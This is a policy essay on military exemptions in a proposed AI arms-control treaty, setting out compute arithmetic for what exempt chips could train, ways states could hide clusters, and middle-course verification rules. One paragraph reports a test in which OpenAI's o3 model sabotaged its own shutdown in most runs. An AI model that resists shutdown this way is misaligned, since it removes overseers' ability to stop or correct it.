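Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that the United States should not attempt such an agreement. In their view, China wants AI arms control because American courts and institutions would make the United States comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that China did not. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so cheating while others slowed down would help it catch up.

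They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing campaign without any change in the equipment for inspectors to find. They would instead have the United States and its allies deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and talent, without seeking China's agreement.

Dodge and Hochberg are right about models, but their point is a stronger objection to limits on how people use AI than to a limit on the size of training runs. A large training run needs many chips for days or weeks, which gives inspectors something to look for. The AI Frontiers commentary discussed earlier argues that inspectors with broad access could make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide. That argument works best for sites the inspectors already know about, and Dodge and Hochberg have a stronger case about small secret clusters.

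Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War support only half of their case. Other governments knew about the violations but failed to act, and Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought close inspection in Germany had worked. The example is therefore good evidence that a treaty fails when nobody punishes cheating, but not that cheating is impossible to detect.

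Dodge and Hochberg's policy is better than a treaty only if China values a secret lead more than it fears being caught, and if the United States can keep chips from China for long enough to matter. They accept that current controls let many chips through, and they cite estimates that the West's hold on the supply chain will weaken by half in five to ten years.

Scher and colleagues value the secret lead differently. A leader who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would see building it first as a loss, so V in the numerical example becomes negative. If V is −50, hiding a cluster to build superintelligence scores −50 even if the rival has no chance of finding it. Declaring the cluster scores −20, so the leader would declare it out of self-interest.

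This reply works only if leaders in both countries hold that belief and think the other side does too. A leader who expected to keep superintelligence under control would still see a large benefit in building it, and a leader who thought the rival would build it regardless might too.

Even a sincere shared fear of superintelligence would not persuade agencies to declare everything. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a small cluster only to search intercepted messages. Secrecy is worth 10 to the agency, the rival has a 5% chance of finding the cluster, and the other numbers are as in the starting case. Hiding the cluster then scores 4.5 and declaring it scores −20. However much the agency fears superintelligence, it can still keep the cluster secret because it does not think its own work is dangerous. Scher and colleagues' argument therefore gives agencies a stronger reason not to run a secret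 superintelligence project than to declare every cluster.

The two sides' fears overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when researchers had not told it to allow shutdown, and in seven of 100 when they had. Dodge and Hochberg think such behaviour makes it very important to control the spread of advanced AI, but they would do so by keeping it from rivals.

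### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China talked about AI several times in 2026 but have announced no agreement requiring either to declare a military cluster.

In February, the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on military AI at the summit in A Coruña, Spain. Capacity reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The non-binding declaration covered human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. China's refusal fits rather poorly with the claim that it is eager to sign AI agreements and ignore them, although a non-binding text would not have slowed the United States, so China may have had less to gain by signing.

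During the summer, American think tanks urged the two governments to cooperate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that both would benefit from sharing research on AI testing and safeguards, and noted that China already has a system for registering and testing models. The Center for American Progress wanted the presidents to use their September meeting to start slowing the development of the most advanced AI. The governments had not adopted these proposals.

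After the September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could help officials explain an accident before the other side mistook it for an attack, but neither side would learn from it where the other's chips were.

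Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

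Even if both governments put that promise in writing, it would cover only how their armed forces use AI, and the forces could still keep their clusters secret. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that rules about behaviour may be more realistic for technologies in the dead zone, because states can watch for harmful actions without inspecting each other's equipment. But states can then respond only after the damage is done.

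## What would each kind of exemption leave uncovered?

An exemption would leave uncovered every chip a state could lawfully bring under it, which could be far more than its armed forces own today. Treaty drafters could base an exemption on who owns the chips, where they are, what they are doing or how large the cluster is. Without a cap on the total, all four kinds of exemption would tend to expand, because a government can change any of these facts with a contract or building work.

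The draft by Scher and colleagues has no exemption, but Article V would help to police one. It forbids governments to split up, conceal or "otherwise reassign chips" to evade the duty to consolidate. This ban depends on motive, so a government that moved chips to its defence ministry because the ministry needed them could deny that it was evading the duty. Article VI also presumes approval for sales and transfers of chips within a member country, so the technical body would need a good reason to refuse them.

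### Four ways to write an exemption

An exemption by owner would cover all chips that belong to armed forces or intelligence agencies. France's Asgard machine would be exempt from inspection, and so would the Pentagon's planned AI Arsenal sites if the government owned them. El Capitan would still be subject to inspection because it belongs to the Department of Energy, so American negotiators would probably ask for a broader definition of a military owner. A government could extend the exemption to a commercial cluster by buying it and renting most of the computing time back to the company that runs it. At the rate paid for the Stargate Abilene site, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $270 million, including buildings.

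A site exemption would cover anything on a military base, including chips a company owned and rented to ordinary businesses. A government could widen it by inviting developers to build on military land, or by redrawing a base's boundary around an existing data centre. Abilene's planned 1.2 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in just under a day. If inspectors could not enter a base, they also could not look for undeclared chips there.

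An exemption by use would cover declared defence work on any machine, military or commercial. A company commissioned by a ministry to build a general-purpose model for planning and logistics could train it as defence work and later sell a civilian version. If a company with a million H100-equivalents declared a tenth of its chip-hours as defence work, the equivalent of 100,000 chips would be exempt. Inspectors could not challenge the declaration without examining the job, which the exemption would forbid.

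An exemption by size would set a higher limit for military clusters, for example 1,000 H100-equivalents instead of 16. The Monterey machine, at about 182, would be exempt, while a university with the same machine would have to declare it. A government could also build many clusters just below the limit. Twenty clusters of 900 would total 18,000 H100-equivalents, and separate sites can share a training run. For that reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that monitoring may have to include relatively small data centres. It also says that excluding small sites would probably require physical inspections to confirm their chip counts, so an army might have to admit inspectors to prove that it was exempt.

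The size exemption is the easiest to contain, because a treaty could add a cap on each country's total and inspectors could count chips without seeing what they are running. The use exemption is the hardest, because only the owner can check whether the chips are being used as described.

### What exempt chips could train

At 8-bit precision and half their rated speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s:

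10^26 FLOP ÷ 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s ≈ 10.1 million seconds, or 117 days

A cluster of 100,000 would need about 12 days. Training with 16-bit numbers would take twice as long.

A run of that size can now produce a leading model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could therefore miss some highly capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. Ten thousand exempt H100-equivalents could reach that threshold in 12 days.

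The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called Anthropic's figure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing, and noted that the figure includes post-training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more, and that the consequences depend on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require. In his rough example, Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer methods could produce a model of the same level with about 10^26. Ten thousand exempt chips would need one to two years for the 3 × 10^26 FLOP run, depending on the number format.

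An army would not get a leading model just by owning enough chips. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, and a ministry would need similar methods, data and staff. The 117 days also cover only the final run, and developers run many experiments first. But a government could hire the experts or give the work to a company that already employs them, and a use exemption would make that simple.

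### How the gap grows

A fixed number of exempt chips can do more each year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall in required computing, a figure from earlier research led by Anson Ho. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale to compare models over time, and estimates a fall of about sixfold a year.

If reaching an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after n years a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 117 ÷ r^n days to reach it.

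| Years from now | FLOP needed (threefold fall) | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents | FLOP needed (sixfold fall) | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 117 days | 10^26 | 117 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 39 days | 1.7 × 10^25 | 20 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 days | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.3 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.3 days | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 hours |

Running for a full year, the same cluster could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a year-long run three years from now would be equivalent to 8.4 × 10^27 FLOP at today's efficiency, about 17 times the largest training runs known when the draft appeared. If it falls sixfold each year, the equivalent would be 6.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 135 times those runs.

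An exemption with no cap would grow even faster. If a country's exempt chips doubled every nine months, as the world's quarterly additions of computing capacity have, it would have 16 times as many after three years. If the computing needed for a given task also fell to a third each year, the country could do about 430 times as much with those chips.

Both rates of improvement come from years when companies were free to do research. The draft's research restrictions would probably slow progress if states obeyed them, but inspectors would find them harder to enforce at an exempt site. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the threefold rate.

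The training limits at inspected sites also become less effective as the compute needed for a given ability falls. If that amount fell sixfold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would, after three years, take less than the 10^24 FLOP above which the draft bans training. The draft lets the head of the technical body lower the training limits at once in an emergency, although the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Lower limits would not constrain exempt chips that nobody was checking. If the exemption were in the treaty's main text, tightening the exemption would take an amendment that either the United States or China could block.

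Drafters could avoid that by shrinking the exemption on a schedule. To keep its effective power constant, an exemption of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 370 after three years at the threefold rate, or 46 at the sixfold rate. A defence ministry would have to give up working machines each year because of other people's discoveries, and might find that harder to accept than a lower limit at the start.

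Limits based on a model's ability instead of the size of its training run would not close this gap, because someone would have to test the model and an exempt agency would not have to hand it over. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan points out that this measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

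### Running many copies

Exempt chips could also run models that already exist, which limits on training do not touch. With the same model size and chip speed as in the GenAI.mil estimate, 10,000 H100-equivalents could produce:

10,000 × 98.9 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 200 billion ≈ 4.9 million tokens per second

If each copy produced 50 tokens a second, much faster than a person reads, the cluster could run about 100,000 copies at once.

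The draft treaty would allow inference, meaning the running of trained models, even on declared chips. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for its ordinary use to bring superintelligence much closer. They added that if developers trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, a treaty would have to control inference too.

That judgement is now less reassuring. According to IT之家, McCandlish said in December 2026 that AI is starting to do more of the research on algorithms and could speed up progress even if training runs grew little. A hundred thousand copies on an exempt cluster might therefore help find methods for training a stronger model on the same cluster. If the cluster were declared, inspectors would at least have some chance of noticing prohibited research by the copies.

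### Middle courses

Between full inspection and a full exemption, drafters could choose a rule that protects some secrets and still gives rivals something to check.

| Rule | What stays hidden | What rivals can verify | What forces give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed military quota | Much: where the exempt chips are and what they do | Little, unless inspectors can count them | Any unmonitored chips above the quota |
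| Declared but uninspected total | Nearly everything except one figure | Very little: whether the figure is plausible | Secrecy about overall capacity |
| Chips sealed in reserve | Almost everything about past work | A lot: how many chips there are and that they are off | Everyday use of those chips |
| Inference only, with restricted links | Much: data, models and users' questions | A fair amount: the number of chips and their wiring | Large training runs and large simulations |
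| Delayed disclosure | Current work, until the release date | A fair amount, but late | Lasting secrecy |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for a quota. Governments listed their largest warships and their tonnage, agreed to tell each other when they replaced one, and scrapped dozens to get below the limits. A chip quota would be harder to enforce, because an extra rack in a closed hall is easier to hide than a battleship. A treaty should at least set the quota in H100-equivalents rather than number of chips, since newer chips are much faster.

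Requiring armed forces to declare only their total number of chips would burden them the least, but it would also give rivals the least assurance. Foreign analysts could compare the total with sales records and satellite images, which might expose a large lie, but a ministry that understated its holdings by a few thousand chips would probably not be caught. Such declarations are more useful as a first step before a treaty than as a substitute for inspection.

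If chips are sealed, rivals are warned when the owner breaks the seals. A state with 10,000 H100-equivalents in reserve would then need 117 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which might be enough time for diplomacy. However, it would need only 28 hours to reach the draft's limit. A sealed reserve would suit a ministry that mainly feared the treaty would collapse, because the ministry could keep the chips without using them.

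Restricted links work best for protecting a headquarters or intelligence agency that only wants to use finished models. Eight H100s that could not work with any other group would need about 400 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the computing needed for the same ability fell threefold a year, then after three years the group would need about 15 years to reach it. If it fell sixfold a year, the group would need less than two, so even small groups would eventually need some other check. The rule's main weakness is that it would leave all copies of existing models running unobserved.

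Under delayed disclosure, a ministry would give inspectors hashes of its computing records immediately and the records themselves a year later. Many secrets about current operations would have lost their value by then, but the names of intelligence sources would still be sensitive, so some records could never be released.

A one-year delay would work only for small clusters. In a year, 1,000 H100-equivalents can perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors would learn of a 10^26 FLOP run before it was finished. A cluster of 10,000 could have completed three such runs by then. Even the smaller cluster would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and a delay that short would not protect much.

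A ministry could combine several of these rules. It might run its chatbots and analysis tools on chips with restricted links, seal its spare chips, and use a small quota for the few systems it would not show to anyone. That would protect most of its secrets at a much lower risk than exempting all its chips, although someone would still have to count the chips.

### How large is too large?

The case for a modest exemption is that a treaty without the major powers would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries would join only if each could keep a few thousand military chips unmonitored, the treaty could still cover nearly all of the world's roughly 33 million H100-equivalents. The draft already allows some risk for political reasons by letting existing chips keep running,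 though Scher and colleagues recognise that destroying them would make a breakout much slower.

A large exemption could leave out enough chips to break the treaty, even if they were a small share of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement must control any capacity sufficient to violate it. An exemption would also feed suspicion. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and neither could disprove the charge at sites that inspectors may not enter. Other countries would ask for the same terms. If two armies were allowed to keep the means to try building superintelligence, it would also be hard to persuade other countries that nobody can build it safely.

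Both arguments can be right about exemptions of different sizes. What divides them is whether all of a country's exempt chips together could complete a prohibited run before anyone checked on them. Let L be the training limit in FLOP, S the speed of one H100-equivalent as used above, and T the time between checks. The largest safe total is then:

N = L ÷ (S × T)

The table assumes one check a year, perhaps of a sealed power log. The last two columns show how far the total would have to fall after three years to keep the same abilities out of reach.

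| Training limit (FLOP) | Largest exempt total now (H100-equivalents) | After three years, threefold fall | After three years, sixfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (Scher and colleagues) | 32 | 1 | Less than 1 |
| 10^25 (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 320 | 12 | 1 |
| 10^26 | 3,200 | 120 | 15 |
| 10^27 (*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*) | 32,000 | 1,200 | 150 |

The draft's limit leaves almost no room for a military exemption. The Monterey machine alone is nearly six times too large. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a country could exempt that machine and a dozen like it, but not a cluster of 10,000 chips. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would leave room for that cluster at first, but it would also allow everyone to train models with twice the compute of the largest runs known when the draft appeared.

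More frequent checks would allow a larger exemption. With monthly checks, each total in the second column would be about 12 times higher. But a ministry that accepted monthly checks would give up much of the secrecy it wanted the exemption for.

Each national centre in the Pentagon's planned AI Arsenal would have 100,000 H100-equivalents or more, three times the largest total in the table. These are the sites the Pentagon most wants to build, and an exemption large enough to cover them would defeat even the most permissive of these treaties. The United States could still have a modest exemption for its small secret clusters if it agreed to inspection of its largest ones.
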